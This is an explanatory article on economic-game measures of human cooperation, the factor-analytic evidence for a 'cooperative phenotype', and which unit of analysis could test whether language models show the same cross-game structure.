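# Does the human cooperative phenotype replicate in language models?

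## The games, the statistics and the language-model terms

The cooperative phenotype is a proposed human trait, a stable and general tendency to give something up so that someone else benefits. The evidence for it comes from economic games, which are short laboratory tasks in which players divide money or points under fixed rules. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand named the trait in 2014, when they found that people who were generous in one game tended to be generous in others, while their willingness to punish varied separately. Researchers have since had language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same kind of games. It is hard to say whether the models show the same pattern, partly because "the same pattern" can mean two different things.

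### Paying to help

The payoffs below are in points. Except in the trust game, they come from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), which used them to test models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic.

The dictator game is the simplest. One player starts with 100 points, gives any number of them to a partner who has none, and keeps the rest. The partner has no say. Someone who cares only about their own points gives nothing. *Economic Games*, a guide for researchers (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), puts the average human gift at about 30% of the starting amount, with roughly a third of people giving nothing and another third giving half or more. A larger gift is scored as more cooperative.

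In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep them or give them all to the partner. The experimenter doubles whatever a player gives. If both give, each ends with 200. If both keep, each stays at 100. If only one gives, the giver ends with 0 and the keeper with 300. Keeping therefore earns a player 100 points more than giving, whatever the partner does, but two keepers each end with half as much as two givers. Giving counts as cooperating and keeping as defecting. About 47% of people cooperate, though the rate ranges from 5% to 97% across studies, depending on factors such as how strongly the payoffs tempt players to defect and whether the players can talk first.

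The public goods game spreads this conflict over a group. Four players each have 100 points and either contribute them all to a common pot or keep them. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it evenly among all four, whether or not they contributed. Contributing 100 points returns 50 to each player, so the contributor loses 50. If everyone contributes, everyone ends with 200. If only one player keeps their points, that player ends with 250 and the others with 150. Contributing counts as cooperating. Li and Shirado made the choice all-or-nothing. In the standard game, people can contribute any amount, and on average they contribute about 40% of what they hold.

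The trust game has two roles, a trustor and a trustee, each with its own score. Both players start with 100 points. The trustor sends any number of them, the experimenter triples that number, and the trustee returns as much of the tripled sum as they like. In typical human play, going by the averages in Thielmann and colleagues, the trustor sends 50 and the trustee receives 150 and returns about 55, so they finish with about 105 and 195. A selfish trustee would return nothing, and a trustor who expected that would send nothing. Both sending and returning count as cooperating, but sending is a less clear measure because a greedy trustor who expects a profit will also send. Li and Shirado replaced this game with the prisoner's dilemma to keep the interaction simple, so their data contain no trust scores.

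### Paying to punish

In the remaining games, a player can give up points to make someone else worse off. In the ultimatum game, a proposer holds 100 points and offers a share to a responder, who starts with none. If the responder accepts, the split goes ahead, and if the responder rejects, both get zero. Rejecting an offer of 20 punishes the proposer, who loses 80 points, but the responder gives up 20 points to do it. A selfish responder would accept any offer above zero. People hardly ever reject offers of 40% or more and almost always reject offers below 10%. Researchers often ask responders for the smallest offer they would accept, instead of waiting for an unfair offer, and interpret a higher minimum as a greater willingness to punish.

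In second-party punishment, two players start with 100 points each and can cooperate by giving the other 50, which the experimenter doubles. In the case Li and Shirado describe, the player gave and the partner did not, so the player has 50 and the partner has 200. The player can now pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, or do nothing. In third-party punishment, the player is a bystander. Everyone starts with 100 points, and participant B takes from participant C, leaving B with 130 and C with 50. The player can pay 6 points to remove 30 from B, which returns B to 100 and leaves C at 50.

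| Scored decision | Cost to the player | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator: give 30 | 30 | partner gains 30 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: give 100 | 100 | partner gains 200 |
| Public goods: contribute 100 | 50 after the player's own share | three others gain 50 each |
| Trust, as trustor: send 50 | 50, less whatever comes back | trustee gains 150 |
| Trust, as trustee: return 55 | 55 | trustor gains 55 |
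| Ultimatum: reject an offer of 20 | 20 | proposer loses 80 |
| Second-party punishment | 6 | partner loses 30 |
| Third-party punishment | 6 | taker loses 30 |

In each game, a player can give up points to help others, but the amount others receive differs. For each point given up, others get one point in the dictator game, two in the prisoner's dilemma, and three in the public goods game or when the player is the trustor in the trust game. Someone who mostly wants the total to be large therefore has a reason to give in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game, where giving doesn't change the total. As these differences would lead one to expect, Thielmann and colleagues describe the correlations between games as far from perfect.

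### Scores that go together

After every player has played every game, the results fit in a table with one row per player and one column per game. The unit of analysis is whatever each row represents, which is obviously a person in human studies but is not obvious for language models.

A correlation measures whether two columns rise and fall together across the rows. The calculation subtracts the column average from each score, divides by the column's standard deviation (the typical size of a score's difference from the average), multiplies the two results in each row, and averages the products. The result is between −1 and 1. Near 1, the players who give most in one game also give most in the other. Near 0, there is little or no linear relationship between players' scores in the two games. Because the calculation subtracts the averages, a correlation doesn't show whether the players were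 generous overall.

Eight games produce 28 correlations, which is too many to read by eye. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced them. With a single factor F, the model for a player's standardised score in a given game is:

score = loading × F + remainder

The remainders are uncorrelated with F and with one another. A game's loading measures how strongly it depends on F, and if F is also standardised, the loading equals the correlation between the game and F. Because two games share only F, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. The square of a game's loading is its shared variance, the fraction of the variance in its scores that F accounts for.

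Suppose four games all correlate with one another at 0.40. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two games is the product of their loadings, so if the loadings are equal, each is the square root of 0.40, or about 0.63. Each game then shares 40% of its variance with the factor, and the other 60% is specific to that game or is noise. Any two games share only 16% of their variance with each other, which is 0.40 squared. A player's average over the four games would correlate with the factor at about 0.85, which is why researchers who want to measure a general tendency use several games. The one-factor model can also fail. If the dictator and public goods games correlated at 0.80 while every other pair stayed at 0.40, no set of four loadings on a single factor could reproduce all six correlations.

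In *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2017) gave 198 people a battery of games and settled on two uncorrelated factors for 12 decisions. The dictator game had a loading of 0.60 on the factor they named cooperation, and a shared variance of 0.36. Contributions to a public good had a loading of 0.46 and a shared variance of 0.21. Multiplying the two loadings gives a modest implied correlation of about 0.28 between the games. Second-party punishment had a loading of 0.84 on the punishment factor and −0.05 on cooperation. With two factors, the implied correlation is found by multiplying the loadings on each factor and adding the products. For dictator giving and second-party punishment the sum is almost exactly zero, so in this sample how much someone gave away did not help predict whether they would punish.

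A general factor is one on which all the measures in a set load, here all the cooperation games. It summarizes the correlations among them but doesn't show what causes them. A disposition to help that affects play in all the games could produce a general factor, but so could a habit of answering experimenters in a certain way, or differences in how well people follow the instructions.

### What is playing when a model plays

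A model is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the model from a virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation. "Instance" has that meaning below. Li and Shirado list eight models, but two of these are Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on, so there are only seven sets of weights. They ran each of the eight 100 times in every game, because one run can differ from the next. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words or word fragments, and the software draws from them. Temperature controls how random the draw is. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Researchers also cannot always choose the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value but the default, according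 to Anthropic's release notes.

The context is the text a model can draw on while it writes, including the earlier part of the conversation. If a researcher asks for a dictator decision and then a public goods decision in the same conversation, the context for the second decision includes the first answer. A fresh context is a new conversation with no record of earlier games. A persona is a character or trait profile that a prompt tells the model to play, such as a retired nurse who distrusts strangers. A model may still be playing a character without such a prompt. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that models learn to simulate many characters during their first stage of training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users normally talk to.

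### Level and structure

Models and people have a level match when they cooperate at similar average rates, and a structural match when they have the same pattern of correlations between games, whatever the averages. Either can occur without the other, as the invented scores in the next table illustrate. Each group has four units, and each number is the percentage of points that a unit gave or contributed.

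| Unit | People: dictator | People: public goods | Models A: dictator | Models A: public goods | Models B: dictator | Models B: public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 70 |
| Average | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Correlation between the games | 0.60 | | 0.00 | | 0.60 | |

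Group A has the same numbers in each column as the people, but in a different order, so the averages match while giving in one game is unrelated to giving in the other. It matches the people in level but not in structure. Group B consists of the human scores with 30 points added to each. Its members are far more generous than the people, but the correlation between the games is unchanged. Someone who looked only at averages would pick group A as the human-like one.

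Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 public goods runs. That is well above typical human contributions, although the model's choice was all-or-nothing. The result measures the level of cooperation in one game, so it doesn't show whether models that contribute more also give more in the dictator game. Testing that requires many units, each with a score in several games. A correlation can be calculated from four units, but it is nearly worthless as evidence because, by the usual approximation, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.60 runs from about −0.85 to 0.99. With eight units it runs from −0.18 to 0.92, and with 198, the size of Chierchia and colleagues' sample, from 0.50 to 0.68.

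If the eight decisions in the earlier table had a roughly human-like structure, the 10 correlations among the five cooperative decisions and the three among the punishing decisions would be positive, and the 15 between a cooperative and a punishing decision would be close to zero. The question is whether tables built from language models have that structure, with a general factor across the cooperation games and punishment largely unrelated to it. If they do, the cause could be a disposition that shapes a model's choices across games, or imitation of the human-written text on which the model trained. The resemblance could also be only numerical, because a row that stands for a model or a persona is a different kind of thing from a row that stands for a person.

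## The cooperative phenotype in people

### The 2014 study

The human pattern that language models would have to match comes mainly from *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, 2014). The researchers recruited 576 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each person made eight decisions in a set of games that did not include the prisoner's dilemma, playing each game for one round. Four decisions were cooperative: giving in the dictator game, contributing to a public good, and sending and returning money in the trust game. Three were punishing: the smallest ultimatum offer a person would accept, second-party punishment and third-party punishment. The eighth, a bid in an auction where every bidder pays, measured competitiveness.

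The average correlation between two cooperative decisions was 0.407, and the average between two punishing decisions was 0.231. Cooperative and punishing decisions were almost uncorrelated with each other, and competitiveness was unrelated to cooperation. With 576 rows in the table, a single correlation of 0.407 has a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.47, so chance is very unlikely to explain the cooperative cluster.

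Peysakhovich and colleagues then ran a factor analysis and kept two factors. They rotated the factors, which redistributes the loadings without changing the correlations they imply. They used varimax rotation, which pushes each game towards a large loading on one factor and a small loading on the other. After rotation, the cooperative decisions loaded on one factor and the punishing decisions on the other. Because varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated, the rotated solution can't by itself show that cooperation and punishment are unrelated. The evidence for that is the near-zero correlations in the original table.

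One number in the paper is hard to reconcile with the others. Peysakhovich and colleagues report that the two factors explain 79% of the variance. With uncorrelated factors, the variance explained is the sum of the squared loadings divided by the number of decisions. If each decision depends on only one factor, 79% means an average squared loading of 0.79 and a typical loading of 0.89. Two cooperation games with loadings of 0.89 would correlate at 0.79, which is nearly twice the average that the researchers observed. Working backwards from the correlations gives loadings of about 0.64 for the cooperation games (the square root of 0.407) and 0.48 for the punishment games (the square root of 0.231). For four cooperative and three punishing decisions, the variance explained is then:

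(4 × 0.407 + 3 × 0.231) / 7 = 0.33

Principal components analysis, a related method that also counts the variance specific to each game, gives about 53% from the same correlations, still far below 79%. The published percentage may be a share of the variance that the games have in common, which some statistical programs report instead of the share of total variance. If the 33% figure is right, a person's choice in any one game depends more on that game and on noise than on a general tendency.

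Peysakhovich and colleagues also looked for cooperation outside the games. In a test with 497 people, those who had cooperated more in the games put more effort into helping with proofreading. People's average cooperation in the games correlated with their endorsement of cooperative values, but not with how often they reported having helped others.

Another 345 people provided data on stability, making their earlier and later decisions an average of 124 days apart. The correlation between earlier and later cooperation is 0.36 in the text of the paper (95% interval 0.26 to 0.45) and 0.41 in a figure caption. The second number is inside that interval, and the conclusion is the same with either. Cooperation four months apart was about as closely related as cooperation in two different games played in one sitting. If people's mood on the day had produced the correlations between games, the correlation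 over time should have been much lower.

### Other countries and other games

*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) covers more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. It reports correlations but no factor loadings, and most participants played only some of the games. In Norway, 5,244 people played the dictator game, but only 605 of them also played the public goods game. Only the correlation between those two games is available in all four countries. The intervals below use the same approximation as those above.

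| Country | People who played both games | Correlation between dictator and public goods | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 605 | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| United States | 582 | 0.31 | 0.23 to 0.38 |
| Austria | 320 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Sweden | 199 | 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.25 |

All four correlations are positive, but the European ones are well below the 2014 average. The differences may not be due to nationality, because the Swedes and Austrians were students in a laboratory, the Americans were adults who answered online, and the Norwegians belonged to a nationally representative panel.

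The Norwegian prisoner's dilemma fits less well. Cooperation in it correlated at 0.13 with public goods contributions and at 0.05 with dictator giving, which is indistinguishable from zero even with 915 people. These correlations are probably lower because the prisoner's dilemma was a yes-or-no choice, which carries less information than an amount, and because participants played it about four months after the other two games.

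In the Norwegian data, punishment correlated at 0.04 to 0.05 with the dictator game, the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. These correlations agree with the 2014 result, but punishing cost participants nothing in the Norwegian study, so they are weak evidence about people's willingness to pay to punish.

To test whether behavior was stable, Reigstad and colleagues used the 2014 paper's classification. People who gave nothing in both the dictator and the public goods game were defectors, people who gave everything in both were super-cooperators, and those in between were cooperators. Four months later, the Norwegian defectors cooperated at a rate of about 30%, compared with 21% for the American defectors in the 2014 data. In both countries, the rate was roughly 50% for cooperators and roughly 60% for super-cooperators.

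They also gave each person a stability score from 0 to 1, which is one minus the absolute difference between the person's average cooperation at the two times. About 71% of people scored above 0.67, which they call high stability. This is only modest evidence of stability, because about 55% would score above 0.67 even if each person's two averages were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and more would if the averages clustered near the middle. The differences between defectors and cooperators are better evidence that people keep their relative positions.

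*Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* (Claessens, Sibley and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to repeating the original set of games. In this New Zealand study, 991 people played the same cooperation and punishment games for real money, but two versions of the stag hunt, in which a joint project pays off only if every player contributes, replaced the auction. The researchers preregistered the prediction that cooperation and punishment would form two factors.

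Most correlations between cooperative decisions were positive and significant, and they ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. Those between punishing decisions ranged from 0.11 to 0.49. Correlations between the two kinds of decision were mostly non-significant or negative. Principal components analysis of the original games produced a cooperation component and a punishment component, which together explained 44% of the variance, compared with 53% when the same method is applied to the 2014 correlations. When the researchers added the stag hunts, the two components remained and explained 41% of the variance.

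Claessens, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*, analysed 897 people from the same panel, who played the games in the same months of 2019. The two papers therefore amount to one replication with two sets of outcomes. The cooperation factor correlated at 0.16 with belief in climate change and at 0.10 with self-reported sacrifices for the environment. In the 2023 paper, people with higher cooperation scores were less inclined to favour hierarchy between social groups (standardised coefficient −0.24).

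The best sources for factor loadings are the 2017 study by Chierchia and colleagues and a second 12-decision study from the same German research group. The second study, *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* (Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues, 2021), repeated the analysis with new participants. The table gives each decision's loading on the two factors.

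| Decision | 2017: cooperation | 2017: punishment | 2021: cooperation | 2021: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, sending | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Trust game, returning | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Dictator giving | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Public goods contribution | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Charitable donations | 0.42 | −0.14 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| Ultimatum offer | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
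| Restraint with a shared resource | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.39 | −0.21 |
| Helping another player through a maze | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Second-party punishment | −0.05 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Third-party punishment | 0.09 | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ultimatum rejection | −0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Impunity game rejection | 0.02 | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.46 |

The two factors explain 33% of the variance in the 2017 data and 31% in the 2021 data, close to the 33% calculated above from the 2014 correlations. In both studies, the researchers first let the factors correlate and found almost no correlation (below 0.04 in 2017 and −0.1 in 2021), so the rotation did not create the separation between cooperation and punishment. Several loadings differed by 0.10 to 0.15 between the samples, even though the same group ran similar games both times. A comparison with language models should allow for at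 least that much variation.

The last row suggests that the label "punishment" may be too narrow. In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses it, while the proposer keeps their own share. Rejecting therefore harms only the responder, yet it loads at about 0.45 on the same factor as decisions that take money from others. The factor may reflect protest against unfair treatment as well as a wish to punish it.

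These studies also show that people's level of cooperation can change with the situation while the factor structure stays the same. Before the games in the 2017 study, some participants expected to spend time with puppies, which made them feel caring, and others expected to lead a group project, which made them feel powerful. The caring group scored 0.47 higher on the cooperation factor than a control group, and the powerful group punished more than the caring group. After the researchers removed two games whose loadings differed between the groups, the remaining loadings did not differ detectably. In the 2021 study, selfish participants whom the researchers had frightened with a simulated job interview cooperated about as much as prosocial participants.

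### Weaker and contrary results

Haesevoets, Folmer and Van Hiel (2015), in *Cooperation in mixed-motive games*, found an average correlation of only 0.22 among seven games. They needed two factors to describe the games, and the factors correlated at 0.45. They concluded that dispositions have little effect on behaviour in such games, since one game explains under 5% of the variance in another (0.22 squared). McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, object that this is the wrong calculation. If the games loaded equally on a common factor, that factor would explain 22% of the variance in each game. They add that measures of a broad trait should correlate at only about 0.15 to 0.20, because near-identical measures would capture something narrow.

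Both calculations are right. Correlations of this size are too weak to predict a person's public goods contribution well from one dictator decision, but they can show whether the games have something in common if many people have played many games.

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game to test a theory in which people dislike unequal payoffs. The theory predicted the group's behaviour in each game reasonably well but did worse for individuals, and the motives it seemed to capture in different games were weakly correlated within the same people. This is a human example of a level match without a structural match, because a theory can fit the average in every game without identifying anything that individuals carry from game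 to game.

People also differ in economic behaviours other than cooperation. In *Econographics* (2023), Chapman, Dean and colleagues measured 21 behaviours, including generosity, patience and attitudes to risk, in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They needed six components to summarise the correlations between these behaviours. This result is compatible with a general factor for cooperation games, but not with one for all economic decisions.

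The finding that cooperation and punishment are separate also has an exception. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017) had 170 people play a dictator game and then decide, as third parties, whether to pay to punish other dictators. Dictator giving correlated with total punishment at 0.32 (95% interval about 0.18 to 0.45). Of the 88 people who punished at all, 75 had given at least 40% as dictators.

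One reason for the difference may be that both tasks in this study concerned the same norm. A person who thinks that dictators should share has a reason both to share and to punish those who don't. But generous dictators also spent slightly more on punishing dictators who had split the money equally (a correlation of 0.19), even though an equal split doesn't break that norm. Part of the link may therefore be a general readiness to spend points. In the 12-decision studies, third-party punishment loaded on the cooperation factor at 0.09 and −0.01, so the result from Zhao and colleagues remains an outlier, though it shouldn't be ignored.

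Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, challenge the idea that people fall on a single scale from selfish to cooperative. At a fair in Barcelona, 541 people played two-person games in which each player earned 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. The payoffs to a lone defector (5 to 15 points) and a lone cooperator (0 to 10) varied from round to round.

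These two numbers determine which game the players face. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the partner does. In the stag hunt, cooperating pays more only if the partner cooperates too. In the snowdrift game it pays more only if the partner defects, and in the harmony game it always pays more. The researchers calculated each person's rate of cooperation in the four games and used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar rates. The best division had five groups:

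| Group | Share of people | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | cooperate only when the partner can't end up ahead |
| Pessimists | 21% | cooperate in the harmony and snowdrift games |
| Optimists | 20% | cooperate in the harmony game and the stag hunt |
| Trustful | 17% | cooperate almost everywhere |
| Undefined | 12% | cooperate about half the time, with no clear pattern |

Optimists and pessimists are hard to reconcile with a general factor, because each group cooperates in a game where the other defects. Suppose that everyone followed their group's rule exactly and that the undefined group cooperated half the time. Given the group sizes, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would correlate at 0.56 with cooperation in the stag hunt and at 0.55 with cooperation in the snowdrift game, but the stag hunt and the snowdrift game would correlate with each other at only 0.04. One factor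 can't produce these correlations. Since no loading can exceed 1, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game would need loadings of at least 0.56 and 0.55, which would make the correlation between them at least 0.31.

Real players are noisier than this, and a clustering algorithm will divide people into groups even when they vary smoothly. The 2014 games also differed in that cooperating in all four costs the player money whatever anyone else does, except that a trustor may get the money back. A general factor could hold for costly help but not extend to games where players mostly have to guess what their partner will do. However, the stag hunt did fit the cooperation factor in New Zealand. None of the studies with a factor analysis included a snowdrift game.

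### What the factor could be

Peysakhovich and colleagues interpret the cooperation factor as a broad trait, a "domain-general and temporally stable inclination towards paying costs to benefit others". They say that expectations, reciprocity and a preference for equal or efficient outcomes also influence play. The main alternative explanations for the factor are people's expectations about one another, misunderstanding of the rules, and features that all the games share.

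Expectations matter in games where the result depends on a partner. Someone who believes that strangers are decent has a reason to send money in the trust game, and may feel more comfortable contributing to a public good. Differences in optimism about others could therefore make these decisions correlate even among people who are equally willing to help. For this reason, Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, considered people's expectations of others as well as their preferences. McAuliffe and colleagues cite their work among the studies that found strong correlations between games.

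The dictator and the trustee don't need to predict what their partner will do. The dictator's partner makes no choice, and the trustee already knows how much the trustor sent. In the data of McAuliffe and colleagues, the dictator's and trustee's decisions correlated at 0.56 after correction for measurement error, compared with 0.54 for the dictator and trustor and 0.47 for the trustor and trustee. Expectations can therefore add to the correlations between some games, but they can't fully explain the general factor. They may also result partly from the trait, because cooperative people may assume that others are like themselves.

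Misunderstanding could also make giving correlate across games, if players who don't see that keeping the money earns them more give about half in every game, while players who do see it keep everything. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, make a similar argument about the public goods game. They argue that contributions have more to do with how far people have learned what earns them more than with fairness towards others who contribute.

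Confusion is common. In the New Zealand sample, 323 of 897 people failed at least one comprehension question about the cooperation games. When Claessens and colleagues excluded all of them, the main results, the links with climate attitudes, did not change. Confusion also doesn't easily explain why punishment forms a separate factor. People who choose a middling amount because they are confused should do the same when they punish, which would create a positive correlation between cooperation and punishment that most studies don't find. Confusion probably adds some noise, and perhaps some correlation between the more complicated games, but it is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

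Shared features of the games are harder to rule out as an explanation for the correlations. In every game, participants receive money they did not earn and play with anonymous strangers they will not meet again. A habit that operates only under these odd conditions would make behavior in the games correlate but would have no bearing on ordinary cooperation. Distinguishing such a habit from a broad trait requires evidence of how the same people behave in other settings, which McAuliffe and colleagues designed their study to collect.

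### The bifactor test

McAuliffe and colleagues recruited 276 people, 221 of them students at the University of Miami and the rest from the surrounding county. Each person played six rounds as dictator, six as trustor and six as trustee. The stakes were up to a dollar a round, and participants didn't learn the results. They then filled in questionnaires about their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness and decided how much of their winnings to donate to three charities. Each had also named five people who knew them well. After the laboratory sessions, 587 of these friends, relatives and partners completed the same questionnaires about the participants. Peer reports are useful because a participant who wants to look generous in a laboratory can't control them.

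People played six rounds of each game so that each decision could be split into a part shared across games, a part specific to one game, and a remainder. With a single round, as in 2014, nobody can tell how much of a person's dictator decision is noise and how much is a consistent response to the dictator game.

The researchers first fitted a model with one factor behind all 18 decisions. It fitted badly, with a root mean square error of approximation, a standard measure of misfit, of 0.163. Values below about 0.06 usually count as good. A model with a separate factor for each game fitted well, at 0.034. The three factors correlated at 0.53 to 0.63, so people who scored high on one tended to score high on the others.

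They then rewrote the three-factor model as a bifactor model, in which each decision can depend on a general factor and on a factor specific to its game. The version they chose has one game without a specific factor. With G as the general factor, D as the dictator factor and T as the trustor factor, the model is:

trustee decision = loading × G + remainder

dictator decision = loading × G + loading × D + remainder

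trustor decision = loading × G + loading × T + remainder

G is uncorrelated with D and T, though D and T may correlate with each other. The trustee decisions have no specific factor, so G is whatever those six decisions have in common, and the model estimates how much of it appears in the other games. The game factors correlate at 0.53 to 0.63, so G accounts for roughly 28% to 40% of the consistent variance in the dictator and trustor decisions, and most of the consistent variance in each of those games is specific to that game.

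The model fits equally well whichever game serves as the reference, so fit can't be used to decide which one is right. McAuliffe and colleagues chose the trustee's decision because reciprocity, equity and equality all favour returning money, which makes it more like everyday cooperation than the dictator game. A different reference would have produced a somewhat different general factor. They also used only two of the usual games, leaving out the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma.

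The last step tested whether the general factor, G, predicted the questionnaire results. Individual games had predicted them poorly. Dictator giving correlated at 0.04 with self-reported altruism and 0.03 with peer-reported altruism. G did better, as one would expect if the parts specific to each game obscured a shared component. But 200 people returned at least a week later to play again, and the results for their second session, on the right of this table, were weaker.

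| Questionnaire | G from the first session | G from the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, self-report | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Altruism, peer report | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Trust, self-report | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Trust, peer report | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness, self-report | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trustworthiness, peer report | 0.33 | 0.24 |

In the first session, five of the six correlations were statistically significant, the exception being the one with self-reported trustworthiness. In the second session, only the correlation with peer-reported trustworthiness was significant, and it stopped being significant once the model included the dictator and trustor factors as predictors. The average correlation fell by nearly half, from 0.21 to about 0.12. The smaller second sample also made small correlations harder to detect, so the loss of significance does not mean the correlations disappeared. The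 drop for self-reported trust was itself statistically significant.

The loss of prediction is odd because the differences between people were stable. Decisions in the first session correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with the same decisions in the second, so the people who gave most the first time mostly did so again. But average giving in the dictator game fell from 36% to 29%, returns in the trust game from 42% to 36%, and charitable donations from 54% to 38%, while the amount trustors sent hardly changed.

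McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that people arrive with habits from ordinary life, where generosity protects their reputation, and that some learn from the first session that it earns them nothing in the laboratory. Scores in the second session would then partly measure how far people had adapted to the games. An effect peculiar to the first day, such as a wish to look good in both the games and the questionnaires, is a less convincing explanation because it wouldn't account for the peer reports. Those also matched first-session behaviour better than second-session behaviour, even though other people wrote them, sometimes weeks or months later.

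On this account, the general factor is broad but not necessarily altruistic. McAuliffe and colleagues point to experiments in which giving dropped considerably when people could keep the money without revealing that they had made a selfish choice. Many people who share in the standard games may be trying not to look stingy. Concern for reputation would still be a trait that affects many situations, but it isn't the same as wanting others to do well.

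The first-session results favour a broad trait over shared features alone, since a habit confined to anonymous games with free money shouldn't predict what someone's friends say about them. But the correlations are only around 0.2, so shared features could still play a large part. The games in this study correlated more strongly with one another than broad measures usually do, which McAuliffe and colleagues interpret as a sign that much of the overlap comes from the narrow situation. Experience with the games also matters. The 2014 participants came from Mechanical Turk, where many people have played such games before, while most of the Miami study's evidence that the factor predicts everyday behaviour comes from people's first session.

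### What a replication has to reproduce

The following results describe differences between people, not changes within one person. A study of any other kind of player would have to find the same results to count as a replication.

1. Cooperation games correlate positively with one another. Human averages run from about 0.2 to 0.4 when people play one round of each game, and some pairs, such as the Norwegian dictator game and prisoner's dilemma, come close to zero.
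2. A general factor runs through the cooperation games, with loadings of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 on each. Loadings close to 1 would be a mismatch, because in people more than half of the variance in each game is specific to that game or is noise.
3. Punishing decisions correlate with one another and form their own factor, which includes costly rejections that harm nobody else.
4. The cooperation and punishment factors are nearly uncorrelated even when the analysis allows them to correlate. Human estimates lie between about −0.1 and 0.04, although dictator giving and third-party punishment correlated at 0.32 in one study.
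5. Players keep their relative positions over time, with a correlation of about 0.4 across four months.
6. The general factor predicts cooperation outside the games, weakly (at about 0.1 to 0.3) and more reliably for people who are new to them. The best evidence comes from sources other than the player's own account, such as peer reports or actual help.
7. The loadings stay roughly the same when a change of mood or motive raises or lowers average cooperation.
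8. The pattern appears in a table with enough separate rows to show it. The human factor analyses used samples from just under 200 people to nearly 1,000.

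## What can serve as a unit when the players are language models

A correlation between two games needs units that have a score in both games and can carry a disposition from one to the other, as a person does. When the players are language models, the researcher has to choose the unit from four candidates.

| Unit | What differs between units | What carries over from game to game | Closest human counterpart |
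|---|---|---|---|
| An instance in a fresh context | the luck of the draw | nothing that differs between instances | one decision by one person |
| One conversation with all the games | the luck of the draw, then the record of earlier answers | the text of the conversation | a person in a single sitting |
| A persona | the profile in the prompt | the profile, if every game's prompt repeats it | a person, or an actor playing one |
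| A model | the weights | the weights | a person who plays each game many times |

### Separate runs of one model

An instance that starts in a fresh context and plays one game has only one score. A researcher can run a model 100 times in each game, as Li and Shirado did, and pair run 17 of the dictator game with run 17 of the public goods game, but the number 17 only records the order of the runs. Shuffling one column would therefore leave the table equally valid, whereas in a table of people it would destroy the correlation between games.

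The expected correlation between the two columns is zero. Suppose the model cooperates with probability p in one game and q in the other. The software samples each run independently, so the probability that both runs in a table row cooperate is pq. The covariance is that probability minus the product of the two separate probabilities, which is pq − pq = 0. In a table of 100 rows, the correlation would usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2 by chance.

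A higher temperature makes the runs differ more from one another, but it doesn't link a run in one game to a run in the other. If every run gives the same answer, the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by a standard deviation of zero. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave models a questionnaire about values. At temperature 0, with only the questionnaire and its instructions in the prompt, some scores from Google's Gemma 2 27B did not vary, so they could not calculate the correlations for that condition.

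A correlation of zero here doesn't show that the model lacks a cooperative disposition. If a generous person played both games 100 times and forgot everything between rounds, giving slightly more than usual in one round would not affect the next. The correlation across rounds would be about zero, even though this person is generous in both games. The cooperative phenotype is a pattern of differences between individuals, and 100 rounds from one individual contain no such differences.

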